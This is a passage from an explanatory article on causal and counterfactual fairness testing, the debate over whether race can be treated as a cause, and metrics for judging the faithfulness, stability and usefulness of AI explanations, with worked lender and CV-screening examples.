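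The first half of the argument is correct under its assumption, but the assumption can fail. In the graph that Rho and colleagues inferred for COMPAS, race has no causal route to the risk score, and unobserved common causes explain the whole association between the two. Under this graph, COMPAS is counterfactually fair with respect to race, even though African-American defendants were 25 percentage points more likely than others to receive a high score. Rho and colleagues still consider this gap unfair. Their introductory example includes an arrow from race to prior criminal record, because judges may treat the same act more strictly depending on the defendant's race. Adding that arrow to the COMPAS graph could make COMPAS counterfactually unfair.

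Anthis and Veitch (2023), in *Causal Context Connects Counterfactual Fairness to Robust Prediction and Group Fairness*, find that which group fairness measure is equivalent to counterfactual fairness depends on how the data arose. In their analysis, it is demographic parity when the problem is measurement error, equalised odds when people entered the data because of their outcomes, and calibration when they entered because of their inputs. Calibration requires a given score to correspond to the same risk in every group.

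### Selected samples

Most datasets contain only people who passed some earlier selection. Fawkes, Evans and Sejdinovic (2022), in *Selection, Ignorability and Challenges with Causal Fairness*, argue that this undermines the usual causal models. Those models imply that the men in the data, had they been born female, would on average have resembled the women in the data. This assumption, called ignorability, is safe in a randomised trial, where chance decides who gets the treatment, but doubtful for law-school applicants. In the 1950s, for example, many of the men who went to college would not have gone if they had been born female, so they would have had no GPA to compare.

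The ignorability assumption is demonstrably false in some datasets. The Adult dataset consists of US census records that meet certain conditions, such as minimum earnings, and researchers use it to predict who earns more than $50,000. Women were 47.5% as likely as men to be included, but a woman who met the conditions was certain to be. For ignorability to hold, the same woman would have needed an inclusion probability of 1/0.475, or about 2.1, if she had been a man. No probability can exceed 1, so none of the usual models can give the right counterfactuals for this dataset. Fawkes and colleagues point out that published work on path-specific fairness has relied on the Adult dataset.

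They also prove that a system that is fair according to one of these models has equal selection rates among the people in the data. They argue that this may be the only kind of fairness it has if ignorability fails.

Selection can be especially unfair to people who overcame an obstacle. Fawkes and colleagues imagine a disability that halves the time someone can study. An applicant who reaches law school despite it is probably exceptional, but the usual model would treat her as an average applicant without the disability. Silva replies that counterfactual fairness can recognise her talent. If nobody would have scored lower without the disability, a disabled candidate would have scored at least as high without it as a non-disabled candidate with the same actual score. A fair predictor can reward this.

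Silva's answer works if the causal model is right, but selection can make the fitted model wrong. Suppose that scores without the disability are spread evenly from 0 to 100, that the disability lowers the score of everyone who has it by 20 points, and that only people who score at least 70 apply. Applicants without the disability then average 85. Those with it average 75, and would have averaged 95 without it. A model fitted only to applicants would estimate the disability's effect as the difference between 85 and 75, which is 10 points. It would predict that a disabled applicant who scored 75 would have scored 85 without the disability, when she would have scored 95.

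## Does it make sense to ask how someone of another race would have been treated?

Swap tests and structural counterfactuals differ only in what else changes when a tester changes a person's race. Both assume that race can be changed in an individual case. Some legal scholars and philosophers reject this assumption. If they are right, "the effect of race" on a decision may not refer to anything definite. The debate is mostly about race, but similar arguments apply to sex, religion and disability.

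### The older objection

In 1986 the statistician Paul Holland argued that there is "no causation without manipulation". Researchers can give a drug to one patient and withhold it from another, but they can't assign anyone a race, so in Holland's view race can't be a cause. In *Identifying Causes of Test Unfairness*, Suk and Lyu (2026) contrast this view with a school that follows Judea Pearl and accepts causes nobody can manipulate, such as the moon's pull on the tides.

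Greiner and Rubin (2011), in *Causal Effects of Perceived Immutable Characteristics*, offer a different reply, which is to study the effect of perceived race instead of race itself. A researcher can change what an employer or a judge perceives without changing the person being evaluated. This approach works well for AI systems because a tester can easily change a name or word in a model's input. However, the approach leaves open whether changing the word amounts to changing the race.

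### The constructivist objection

Kohler-Hausmann (2019), in *Eddie Murphy and the Dangers of Counterfactual Causal Thinking*, accepts that researchers can work around the practical problem. Her title refers to a 1984 television sketch in which the comedian Eddie Murphy wears white make-up to find out how New York treats a white man. Studies with fictitious applicants follow the same logic, and her objection to it would apply even if the disguise were perfect.

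As a social constructivist about race, Kohler-Hausmann takes racial categories to be products of history, including slavery, colonisation and segregated housing, not biology. On this view, a name or skin colour is only a sign of the category, so a study that changes the sign and holds everything else fixed measures reactions to the sign. The sign also affects how people interpret everything else. She notes that wearing a hoodie can have fatal consequences because of the wearer's race. Two people who match on paper may therefore seem different to the person judging them.

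She concludes that no measured difference can establish discrimination by itself. Calling an act discriminatory both describes and condemns it, so establishing discrimination also requires an account of what the racial categories are and a moral theory of what is fair.

Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2024), in *What Is Perceived When Race Is Perceived and Why It Matters*, extend the argument to perceptions of race. Researchers often compare how courts treat Black and white defendants with the same criminal record and social class. Holding these fixed would make sense if perceiving someone as Black involved no beliefs about record or class, but Hu and Kohler-Hausmann find that assumption implausible. If it does involve such beliefs, holding record and class fixed removes part of the effect the researchers set out to measure. They may still have a good reason to do so, such as thinking that defendants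 with the same record deserve the same treatment, but this is a moral judgement that researchers rarely state.

A technical version of the objection concerns "modularity", the requirement that one can change each variable in a causal model without directly changing the others. *Modeling Discrimination with Causal Abstraction* (Mossé, Schechtman and colleagues, 2025) illustrates it with colours. Nobody can change an object from red to blue without changing its shade, so a model in which being red causes being crimson makes no sense. If certain names, colleges and neighbourhoods are part of what it means to be Black in a given society, a model in which race causes them has the same flaw. The objection also applies to structural counterfactuals, because they rely on a causal arrow from group to neighbourhood.

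Hu and Kohler-Hausmann think tests of discrimination are possible, but they want researchers to state and defend their assumptions about what race is and what fair treatment requires.

### The objection in machine learning

Kasirzadeh and Smart (2021), in *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning*, argue that counterfactual tests of algorithms may depend on an indefensible theory of race. They distinguish three views. Sceptics deny that races exist, so there is nothing to change. Constructivists tie race to social injustice, and arguably nobody can vary race separately from that injustice. This leaves the view that race is a biological attribute, which would make it easy to switch in a model, but that view is scientifically outdated.

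The list omits a view that Mossé and colleagues call "thin" constructionism, which holds that society created the racial categories but only appearance and ancestry determine who belongs to them. A thin constructionist can coherently imagine a person's race being different while their college stays the same.

Kasirzadeh and Smart's second argument would still apply. They imagine that a lender has refused a mortgage to Nora, a Latina applicant. Deciding whether she would have received it had she not been Latina requires deciding which imaginary Nora is most similar to the real one. The imaginary Nora could have the real Nora's income and address, or the income and address she would probably have had as a member of another group. The example lender would refuse a high earner from group B if only the group were changed, but might well approve the same person if income and address were changed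 to match the new group.

They also inaccurately describe counterfactual fairness as keeping everything about a person the same except race. In fact, it uses a causal model to determine which other inputs change with race, although that model also reflects somebody's view of society. Kasirzadeh and Smart recommend caution and list ten questions for designers to answer, including what they take race to be and why their standard of similarity is acceptable.

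### Studying one cue at a time

An invented example makes the replies easier to compare. A model screens CVs that differ only in name and college. The two colleges have the same academic standing, but one is historically Black. These are the shares of candidates the model selects for interview:

| | Other college | Historically Black college |
|---|---|---|
| White-sounding name | 50% | 50% |
| Black-sounding name | 48% | 36% |

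Sen and Wasow (2016), in *Race as a 'Bundle of Sticks'*, agree that race is a social construct and propose to study its elements separately. Researchers can measure the effect of a single racial cue, such as a name, or compare members of the same racial group who differ in one element that someone could change.

In the example, changing to a Black-sounding name loses a candidate 14 points if they attended the historically Black college and 2 points if they attended the other college. Both figures are correct, but neither is the effect of race as a whole. The 14-point figure also fits Kohler-Hausmann's claim that a racial sign changes the meaning of other traits, since attending the historically Black college lowers a candidate's chances only when the candidate also has a Black-sounding name.

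A single element of a category such as race or sex is often easier to act on than the whole category. Suk and Lyu discuss a question about basketball from a 1980s US college entrance exam, which about 27% more male than female test-takers answered correctly. They ask how a woman would have done with the exposure to sport typical of men, rather than how she would have done as a man. If exposure explains the gap, the examiners can rewrite the question.

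### A family of effects

Leavitt (2026), in *Which Effect of Race?*, argues that Sen and Wasow and their constructivist critics share a mistaken premise: that a causal effect of race must hold all else equal. He defines the effect as the difference between one decision-maker's responses to two files,

$$y_i(1,v)-y_i(0,v')$$

where i is the decision-maker facing a particular decision, 1 and 0 are the racial categories, and v and v′ are the other traits in each file. The other traits may be the same or different. Averaging over decision-makers and traits gives a family of effects, with these two at the extremes:

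$$\text{All else equal}=\sum_v\left[\bar y(1,v)-\bar y(0,v)\right]\rho(v)$$

$$\text{Within race}=\sum_v \bar y(1,v)\,q_1(v)-\sum_v \bar y(0,v)\,q_0(v)$$

Here ȳ is the average response to a file. The first effect uses one set of weights, ρ, for both races. The second weights each race's files by how common their traits are within that race, q₁ or q₀. Mixed effects hold some traits fixed and let others vary with race.

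Suppose half the CV model's applicants are Black, and 30% of Black applicants and no White applicants went to the historically Black college. The all-else-equal effect is −8 points if both colleges get equal weight, and −3.8 points if each college is weighted by its share of all applicants. The within-race effect is −5.6 points, because the model selects 44.4% of Black applicants and 50% of White ones.

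All-else-equal comparisons can leave out the people a debate is about. Leavitt's example is a French hiring experiment that compared Muslim and Christian applicants of Senegalese origin to isolate the effect of religion. But public debate in France is mostly about Muslims of North African origin and Christians of European origin.

Researchers usually defend all-else-equal designs as necessary for avoiding bias, but Leavitt finds that this defence combines two conditions. Every decision-maker must have the same chance of receiving each file. Otherwise, harsher prosecutors might read more of the Black defendants' files. Many experiments also make race independent of the other traits, but this is unnecessary if every relevant combination of traits appears. Researchers can then average the responses to each combination and weight those averages for whichever effect they want, so one randomised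 experiment can estimate all of these effects. This is easier with an AI system, since the same model can read every combination.

### Do Hispanic voters prefer Hispanic candidates?

Leavitt applies this to a 2024 experiment by Zárate and colleagues. Hispanic adults in the US listened to a speech by an invented politician called either Josh Martin, introduced as White, or Josué Martínez, introduced as Latino. The speech was either entirely in English or included two sentences of Spanish, spoken with an American or a native accent. One actor recorded every version, and listeners rated the candidate on a scale from 0 to 1. For the Spanish versions, Leavitt took the weights from real candidates for the US House of Representatives who had advertised in Spanish.

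| | American accent | Native accent |
|---|---|---|
| Average rating, Anglo candidate | 0.49 | 0.63 |
| Average rating, Hispanic candidate | 0.49 | 0.62 |
| Share of real Anglo candidates | 96% | 4% |
| Share of real Hispanic candidates | 17% | 83% |

With accent held fixed, the effect of being Hispanic is −0.01 (95% confidence interval −0.05 to 0.03). When each candidate has the accents typical of his group, the effect is 0.10 (0.04 to 0.15). The data show a preference for Hispanic candidates only when the effect of being Hispanic includes the effect of accent.

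The entire 0.10 comes from the accent. Listeners rated the native accent higher for both candidates, so an Anglo politician who spoke Spanish like a native would benefit just as much. Whether this counts as a preference for Hispanic candidates depends on whether speaking Spanish with a native accent is part of being Hispanic.

The null result also applies only to the speeches that included Spanish. In the English version, listeners favoured the candidate they perceived as Hispanic by 0.14. A rough calculation from Leavitt's figures suggests that weighting all three versions equally would give an all-else-equal effect of about 0.04.

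The experiment provides some support for the constructivists. When Josh Martin spoke Spanish with a native accent, 35% of listeners perceived him as Hispanic, compared with 8% when he spoke English. People evidently judged his race partly from his speech, even though the introduction had stated it. Leavitt points out that when a name is the only signal, the measured effect includes any changes in perceived class or foreignness that come with the name.

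When one AI system decides every application and the weights come from the actual applicants, Leavitt's within-race effect equals the gap in selection rates. For the example lender it is 30 points, while the all-else-equal effect is zero with any weights. Leavitt calls every effect in the family causal because each compares responses by the same decision-maker. That reasoning applies here too, but a tester who had already checked demographic parity would learn nothing from the 30 points.

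His argument also assumes that something other than the varying traits determines a person's race. He takes this to be actual or presumed descent, so a White defendant from a mostly Black neighbourhood is unusual but still White. People who pass as another race and racial classifications that change from place to place are harder cases, and Mossé and colleagues raise both as problems for theories based only on appearance and ancestry.

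### Race as a summary of other traits

Mossé and colleagues' own solution uses two causal models of the same situation. The detailed model contains traits such as name, college and neighbourhood, and the coarse model contains race. An "alignment" specifies which combinations of traits count as which race. Within each model, a tester can change one variable at a time. Changing race always involves changing some of the traits, just as changing from red to blue involves changing the shade. This no longer violates modularity because race and the traits are in separate models.

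The alignment must be at least approximately "causally consistent", meaning that detailed changes that amount to the same coarse change have about the same effect. If a bird pecks only at red things, changing an object from crimson to cyan affects its pecking in the same way as changing it from scarlet to turquoise. The CV model fails this condition. For a candidate with a White-sounding name who went to the other college, changing the name lowers the interview rate by 2 points, and changing both name and college lowers it by 14. If both count as changing the candidate's race, "the effect of race" has no single value, and the tester needs finer categories or a rule for combining the two effects.

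Mossé and colleagues consider it largely an empirical question whether race is a useful causal category in a given setting. *Causal Agnosticism about Race* is more sceptical and recommends withholding judgement on whether race is a cause, because the conditions for inferring causation are often not met.

Even with a consistent alignment, the tester must still choose whom to compare. In 2020 the US Supreme Court heard the case of a gay man fired for his sexual orientation. The majority compared him with a woman attracted to men, whom the employer would have kept, and found sex discrimination. The dissenting judges compared him with a woman attracted to women, whom the employer would also have fired.

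Mossé and colleagues therefore argue that a difference in outcomes reveals discrimination only if the groups compared ought to receive similar treatment. To rule out discrimination, a tester would have to check every comparison that matters morally.

### Comparing a woman with the man she would have been

Alvarez and Ruggieri (2023), in *Counterfactual Situation Testing*, turn the constructivist criticism into a testing method. Their principle is "fairness given the difference", a phrase they credit to Kohler-Hausmann. Ordinary situation testing starts with a complainant, such as a woman whom a bank has refused. It finds, say, 50 women and 50 men with finances like hers and compares the two groups' refusal rates. Alvarez and Ruggieri choose the women in the same way, but look for men who resemble the complainant's structural counterfactual. In their example, a woman with a salary of $35,000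 and a balance of $7,048 becomes a man with a salary of $50,796 and a balance of $13,852. The method flags possible discrimination if the women's refusal rate is higher, and gives a confidence interval for the difference.

On 5,000 artificial loan applicants, the new method flagged 20% of the women, compared with 5% for ordinary situation testing. The higher figure doesn't show that the new method is more accurate, because the researchers had built a financial penalty for women into the data and the method used the correct equations for that penalty. The figures also count every case in which the women's refusal rate was higher, even if the difference was not statistically significant.

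In a longer paper with the same title, Alvarez and Ruggieri (2025) acknowledge that a causal model of real applicants has no ground truth and represents an agreed view of the problem. They also reply that critics such as Kasirzadeh and Smart overlook that structural counterfactuals let other attributes change. This addresses the objection to holding everything else fixed, but not the objection about modularity, because the method still treats salary as a separate effect of sex. The numbers may not differ much, since a tester would let salary vary whether it is an effect of being a woman or part of what being a woman means in that society.

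The example lender refuses a high-earning woman from group B. Ordinary situation testing finds no discrimination, because the lender refuses everyone with her income and postcode, whichever group they belong to. If the causal model places her counterpart from the other group in the favoured postcode, the refusal rate is 100% in her comparison group and zero in her counterpart's.

*A New Paradigm for Counterfactual Reasoning in Fairness and Recourse* (Bynum, Loftus and Stoyanovich, 2024) proposes keeping a person's group membership fixed and asking what else would have had to be different for them to get a yes. In its example, an employer hires everyone from the majority group but only qualified people from the minority. Rejected minority applicants needed qualifications that nobody in the majority needed, which reveals the unfairness without imagining anyone in another group. The method is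 less decisive for the example lender, because a refused high earner from either group would have needed the favoured postcode. The tester still has to judge whether that requirement is fair.

### Should the college change with the name?

Suppose a tester changes the name on a real CV from Greg to Jamal. The CV also lists a college, an address, some clubs and ten years of work. None of the replies gives a general rule for which of these the tester should also change.

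Leavitt suggests borrowing a standard from health care. In 2002 the US Institute of Medicine defined racial disparities as differences in the quality of care that do not result from clinical needs, patients' preferences or access to care. Researchers have applied this definition by holding patients' health fixed and letting their socioeconomic status vary with race. An equivalent test in hiring would hold fixed whatever a fair employer may consider and let the rest vary with race.

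By this standard, relevant work experience should stay the same. The address can change, because it rarely affects how well someone does a job. The college is harder to classify, because its name indicates academic standing and sometimes race. Changing it is reasonable if the tester can find another college of equal standing. Otherwise the test may count a legitimate preference for better-qualified candidates as bias.

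Clubs can have the same double meaning. The president of a Black students' society has shown leadership, so a fair White counterpart would be the president of some other society. Replacing tennis with basketball because it seems to suit the name would test the model's reaction to the tester's own stereotype. The gendered descriptors in Keita and colleagues' résumés had the same problem. Data on real applicants are a better guide, but they have to show which traits occur together within each group, not just the overall percentage for each trait.

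Swapping only the name is still a useful test. If the model rejects Jamal but accepts an otherwise identical Greg, few people on any side of this debate would defend the decision. If it treats them alike, the tester has ruled out one kind of unfair treatment but not others.

### What a tester must state

A result has a definite meaning only if the tester states which traits changed with the group, which stayed fixed, and why the people compared deserve the same treatment. A tester who reports an average should also explain why the traits were weighted as they were and where the weights came from. Leavitt reports that fewer than 4% of the articles in one review of survey experiments gave a theoretical reason for their weighting in the main text. If a name is the only signal of race, the tester should report what race the model inferred from it. If the test uses counterfactual versions of real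 people, the tester should show readers the causal model.

Without this information, the example lender's swap test, which showed no effect, would seem to contradict the 30-point within-race effect.

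## How is the quality of an explanation measured?

Suppose the example lender sends every refused applicant the same letter, which gives low income as the reason. The letter is false for a quarter of all applicants, who have a high income and were refused only because of their postcode. It still has some of the qualities people want in an explanation. It is plausible, because lenders do care about income, and stable, because similar applicants always get the same reason.

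Researchers therefore measure several qualities separately. Besides faithfulness and plausibility, they measure stability (how little an explanation changes between similar inputs) and usefulness, such as whether it helps people predict the system's decisions or correct an error in their records. Most of these tests are for explanations that name inputs or give them weights, and a language model's written reasons need different tests.

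### Shapley attribution

Shapley attribution, a form of feature attribution, adapts a method that the mathematician Lloyd Shapley devised for dividing a team's winnings among its members. Here the "winnings" are the difference between the decision about one applicant and the average decision. The software starts from the average, fixes the applicant's inputs one at a time, and records how much each one changes the expected decision. The result depends on the order, so the software averages over all orders:

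$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(d-|S|-1)!}{d!}\,\bigl[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\bigr]$$

Here N is the set of all d inputs, and v(S) is the average decision when the inputs in S are fixed at the applicant's values and the others vary as they do among all applicants.

Suppose a lender refused a high-income applicant because of her postcode. The approval rate is 0.25 overall, 0.5 among people with a high income and 0 among people outside the favoured postcode.

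| Order | Effect of income | Effect of postcode |
|---|---|---|
| Income first | 0.25 to 0.5: +0.25 | 0.5 to 0: −0.5 |
| Postcode first | 0 to 0: none | 0.25 to 0: −0.25 |
| Average | +0.125 | −0.375 |

The two attributions add up to −0.25, the difference between her decision (0) and the average (0.25). With twenty inputs there would be about 2.4 quintillion orders, so software usually estimates the attributions from a sample.

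The numbers depend on which applicant the software compares her with. If it uses an approved applicant instead of the average one, income gets 0, because she and the approved applicant both have a high income, and postcode gets −1. Both sets of numbers are correct, but the first explains why she did worse than average, and the second explains why she did worse than someone the lender approved.

### Removing the inputs that an explanation names

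It is hard to check whether an attribution is faithful, because a direct check requires knowing what the model relied on, and a tester who knew that wouldn't need the attribution. Cai, Ardoin and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation under the Retraining Scheme*, call this a paradox. Testers usually get around it by changing the inputs that the attribution identifies as important and seeing whether the output changes.

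DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, proposed two such metrics for text. Let R be the "rationale", meaning the set of inputs that the explanation names, and let s be the model's probability for the decision it made. Then

$$\text{sufficiency}=s(x)-s(x_R)\qquad\qquad \text{comprehensiveness}=s(x)-s(x_{\setminus R})$$

where the first altered input keeps only R and the second removes R and keeps everything else. Low sufficiency scores are good, because they show that the named inputs produce the decision on their own. High comprehensiveness scores are good, because they show that the model becomes less sure of its decision without those inputs.

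A tester can delete words from a text, but a loan application needs a postcode, so "removing" the postcode means replacing it with those of randomly chosen applicants. Suppose a low income or an unfavoured postcode is enough to guarantee a refusal, and the explanation given for refusing an applicant with both names only the postcode. Sufficiency is 0, a perfect score, because the postcode alone guarantees the refusal. Comprehensiveness is also 0, but on this measure 0 means the explanation fails, because the low income still guarantees a refusal when the postcode is removed.

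Neither score is a mistake. This applicant had two problems, each enough for a refusal, and the explanation named one of them. The metrics disagree about whether that is good enough. The same thing happens with the lender's letter, which names only income:

| Refused applicant | Sufficiency (0 is best) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| High income, other postcode | 0.5 | 0 |
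| Low income, favoured postcode | 0 | 0.5 |
| Low income, other postcode | 0 | 0 |

The letter fails on both metrics for the high earner and passes on both for the applicant with a favoured postcode. The metrics give different results only when both inputs counted against the applicant.

### Checking the weights as well

Sufficiency and comprehensiveness check which inputs an explanation names, but not how much weight it gives them. Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, check the weights with a measure called infidelity:

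$$\text{INFD}=E_I\left[\left(I^{\top}\phi-\left[f(x)-f(x-I)\right]\right)^2\right]$$

To measure infidelity, the tester changes the input by random amounts I and uses the explanation's weights φ to predict how much the output should change. Infidelity is the average squared error of that prediction, so lower is better.

The infidelity score depends on which changes the tester makes. In this example, the lender approves only applicants with both a high income and a favoured postcode, each coded as 1 and the alternatives as 0. If a refused applicant has neither, changing one input at a time never alters the decision, so weights of 0 and 0 get an infidelity of 0, the perfect score. If the tester always changes both inputs, the lender approves her, and the same weights get an infidelity of 1. Weights of ½ and ½ now get a perfect score, but so do weights of 1 and 0, which attribute the refusal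 entirely to income.

Yeh and colleagues prove a general version of this. Tiny changes to one input at a time favour the gradient, while changes to random groups of inputs, with a particular weighting, favour Shapley values. The tester's choice of changes therefore partly determines which explanation method scores best.

A related score in *Quantus*, a software toolkit, measures how closely the weights track the changes in output, from −1 to 1. *Evaluating Local Explainability Metrics for Machine Learning Models on Tabular Data* (2026) uses this score as one of five metrics. If the score is calculated as a correlation, it is undefined for the applicant above when the tester changes one input at a time, because the output never changes.

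Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, prove that infidelity, sufficiency and comprehensiveness can each rank explanations of the same output differently. They built a small model with four yes-or-no features that gives one input a score of 20. Removing the features one at a time lowers the score by 12, 3, 2 and 1. They then compared three explanations:

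| Weights given to the four features | Infidelity (low is good) | Sufficiency (low is good) | Comprehensiveness (high is good) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12, 3, 2, 1 | **0** | 19 | 14 |
| 2, 4, 3, 1 | 25.5 | **13** | 15 |
| 2, 1, 4, 3 | 28 | 14 | **19** |

Each explanation is the best of the three by one metric. The weights in the top row match the effect of removing each feature alone, so their infidelity is zero. But keeping only the two features with the largest weights in that row gives a score of just 1. Removing either the third or the fourth feature alone has a small effect, yet removing both lowers the score from 20 to 1.

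Shanklin and colleagues designed this model to make the metrics disagree, so it doesn't show how often they disagree in practice. Earlier evidence suggests they often do. According to *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), Tomsett and colleagues found that several popular faithfulness metrics correlated only weakly, and that the method that ranked highest on one often ranked lowest on another.

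### Unrealistic inputs and retraining

Removing features can also create inputs unlike any in the model's training data. If a tester replaces an applicant's age with a random one, the application may describe a 22-year-old with thirty years of work experience. The model's output may then change because the application makes no sense, whether or not age was important.

Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, showed how much unfamiliar inputs can reduce a model's accuracy. Their image classifier labelled 76.68% of ordinary photographs correctly. When they replaced a random 90% of the pixels in each photograph with a uniform colour, accuracy fell to 0.5%. New models trained on photographs altered in the same way reached 63.53%. The remaining pixels still contained most of the information needed to classify the photographs, so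 the original model's accuracy fell mainly because the inputs were unfamiliar.

Their solution, called ROAR (remove and retrain), builds this retraining into the test:

1. Use the explanation method to rank the pixels of every training and test image.
2. Replace the highest-ranked pixels, say the top 30%, with a uniform value.
3. Train new models from scratch on the altered images and measure their accuracy.
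4. Compare the fall in accuracy with the fall after removing random pixels.

They first tried it on artificial data with 16 inputs, only four of them informative, and deliberately ranked the useless inputs highest. Without retraining, accuracy fell quickly as inputs were removed, which made this bad ranking look good. With retraining, accuracy stayed the same until the test began to remove the informative inputs. On real photographs, the basic explanation methods did no better than a random ranking. Only two methods, which combine many noisy estimates, clearly beat it.

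Retraining causes its own problems, because the new model is not the one the explanation described and may learn to use inputs that the original ignored. If a tester removed postcodes from the lender's records but left in street names, a retrained model could infer the postcodes from them, so postcode would seem unimportant.

Cai and colleagues argue that another flaw in ROAR explains much of the basic methods' poor results. Suppose whiskers are strong evidence for "cat", and in pictures of dogs they count against "dog". A tester who removes the highest-scoring pixels will delete the whiskers from the cat pictures but leave them in the dog pictures, where their scores are negative. In the altered pictures, only dogs have whiskers. The retrained model can use this to recognise dogs, so accuracy stays high even though the explanation was correct.

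One proposed test keeps the highest-ranked pixels and removes the rest, so a good explanation is one that leaves accuracy high. In a comparison of three gradient-based methods on three small image datasets, with 90% of the pixels removed, all three did worse than random under ROAR. Integrated gradients, which adds up the gradients along a path from a blank image to the real one, was consistently the best of the three under the proposed test.

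Cai and colleagues count the success of integrated gradients in favour of their test, because theory predicts that this method should do best. That reasoning is slightly circular. The test also fills in removed pixels with the same blank value that integrated gradients starts from, which may give the method an advantage. But on SwinT, a larger image model with a different design, integrated gradients was barely distinguishable from random.

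Another flaw is that removing a bird-shaped area from a photograph leaves a hole whose shape reveals that there was a bird. *How to Explain your Unexplainable Video Anomaly Detector* (2026) describes a method called ROAD, which addresses this problem by filling the hole with estimated values instead of retraining the model. But *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) finds that both ROAR and ROAD favour blurry explanations.

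### Randomising the model

A simpler check is to break the model and see whether the explanation changes. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues did this in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018) for methods that highlight the important parts of an image. They replaced the model's learned weights with random numbers, layer by layer, starting from the output. In a separate test, they shuffled the training images' labels and trained a model until it had memorised more than 95% of the shuffled labels. An explanation that reflects what a model has learned should change in both tests.

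Plain gradients and GradCAM, which highlights broad regions of an image, both passed. Guided backpropagation and guided GradCAM failed because their pictures barely changed when the model's weights were random. Those pictures also looked much like the output of an edge detector, a simple program that outlines objects without using the model. With integrated gradients, the outline of a bird was still visible after the researchers had randomised much of the model, although the positive and negative scores were scrambled. Someone judging the explanation by eye could easily have thought it still worked.

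Whether a saliency method passes a sanity check depends partly on the test images. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) used images with several objects, only one of which determined the label. On these images, guided backpropagation highlighted the right object, produced a clearly different saliency map for a random model, and passed.

The lender's letter would fail any version of this test, because refused applicants would still receive a letter about their income if the lender replaced its rule with a coin toss. Passing the test shows only that an explanation depends on the model in some way, and an explanation can do that and still be very inaccurate.

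### Planting a known answer

Testers can avoid the paradox by building a model or dataset for which they already know what matters. *XAI-Units* (2025) does this in the style of unit tests, which programmers use to check one behaviour at a time. *Challenges in Evaluating Explanation Methods for Static and Evolving Data* (2026) describes an earlier experiment by Guidotti in which rule-based explanation methods failed to recover all the relevant features as the number of those features grew. Methods that assign weights also missed relevant features or weighted them wrongly.

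If the tester plants the answer in the data and then trains a model, the model may learn to use something else, and a correct explanation of that model would get a low score. Writing the rule by hand, as with the example lender, avoids this problem, but even a known rule doesn't determine a single correct set of weights. The high earner's postcode can correctly get a weight of −0.375 or −1, depending on the comparison.

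Another approach is to ask people what the right explanation would be. DeYoung and colleagues collected seven text datasets in which people had marked the evidence for each answer, such as the phrases that make a film review positive. An explanation matches a person's marking if the words included in both make up more than half of the words included in at least one. If a person marks words 4 to 13 and the explanation consists of words 1 to 10, they share 7 of 13 words, which counts as a match.

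Agreement with people's markings measures plausibility. If a model classified reviews by their length, a faithful explanation would match nobody's markings. DeYoung and colleagues distinguish plausibility from faithfulness, but the distinction is often overlooked. Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying VXAI*, reviewed 362 publications that proposed ways to evaluate explanations. The most common approach, with 119 publications, was comparison with a known answer. Dembinsky and colleagues warn that when the "known" answer comes from people's markings, the score tends to reflect plausibility instead of faithfulness.

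### Stability

Yeh and colleagues measure stability by making small changes to an input and recording the largest resulting change in the explanation:

$$\text{SENS}_{\max}=\max_{\lVert y-x\rVert\le r}\;\lVert\Phi(f,y)-\Phi(f,x)\rVert$$

Φ is the explanation, y is a nearby input, and r is the largest change the tester considers small. A low value is generally good. If a £10 difference in salary leads to a completely different explanation, an applicant has little reason to trust either one.

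But an explanation that never changes, like the lender's letter, is as stable as possible. A faithful explanation has to change when the model's behaviour does. If the high earner moved to the favoured postcode, the lender would approve her, and her attributions would change from +0.125 and −0.375 to +0.375 each. Yeh and colleagues therefore use stability together with infidelity. They find that averaging an explanation over nearby inputs makes it more stable and, in moderation, also lowers its infidelity.

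### How far to trust the scores

Dembinsky and colleagues found more than 400 metrics in 362 publications and sorted them into 41 groups, 18 of which directly measure faithfulness. Few metrics have a threshold for a good score, so a score of 0.6 often means little on its own. The researchers recommend using several different metrics and comparing each score with that of a random explanation. They also warn against evaluating a method with the metric it was designed to optimise.

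Metrics can also fail for particular models. *A Formal Methodological Framework for Auditing Robustness and Fidelity in Explainable AI* (2026) replaces the most important features, F, with their average values and calculates

$$1-\frac{|f(x)-f(x_{\setminus F})|}{|f(x)|}$$

This formula leaves out a small constant that prevents division by zero. The paper notes that the score is uninformative for a very confident model, because its output hardly changes whatever the tester removes. A more basic problem is that the paper interprets a score near 1 as a sign that removing the features noticeably changed the prediction, but the formula gives 1 when the prediction didn't change at all. An explanation that named only irrelevant features would get a perfect score, and an auditor who relied on the paper's interpretation would approve the wrong explanations.

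### Do more faithful explanations help people?

Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, tested this with 200 people. Participants saw wavy lines that a simulated AI sorted into two classes. Each line contained one decisive stretch, a peak in one class and a valley in the other, among random peaks and valleys of similar size. A heatmap showed which part of the line the AI had used. After 20 practice rounds with feedback, participants predicted the AI's decision on 20 more lines without feedback.

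The researchers set the heatmap's correctness by shifting it sideways so that it covered 100%, 85%, 70% or 55% of the decisive stretch. Each participant saw heatmaps at only one of these levels.

| Correctness of the heatmap | Average share of correct predictions | Participants who could describe what the AI used |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 69.0% | 14 of 51 |
| 85% | 62.5% | 17 of 51 |
| 70% | 54.4% | 4 of 50 |
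| 55% | 52.5% | 2 of 48 |

Guessing would be right 50% of the time. Predictions were clearly worse at 70% and 55% heatmap correctness than at 100%, but the difference between 100% and 85% could have been due to chance. Even with fully correct heatmaps, many people did little better than guessing, probably in part because a heatmap shows where to look but not what to look for.

Raising a faithfulness score slightly may therefore do nothing for users, although a large fall in faithfulness can make an explanation almost useless. The exact percentages probably don't apply to other explanations, such as a loan letter that lists three reasons.

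Asking people whether they like an explanation is a poor substitute for this kind of test. In the same study, participants' ratings were related to their accuracy in predicting the AI only when the heatmaps were fully correct. *Not All Explanations are Created Equal* (Shymanski, Brue and Sen, 2025) argues that most explanations increase satisfaction whether or not they are correct. Almost any method will therefore look good when its users are compared with users who received no explanation.

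### Choosing a metric for loan refusals

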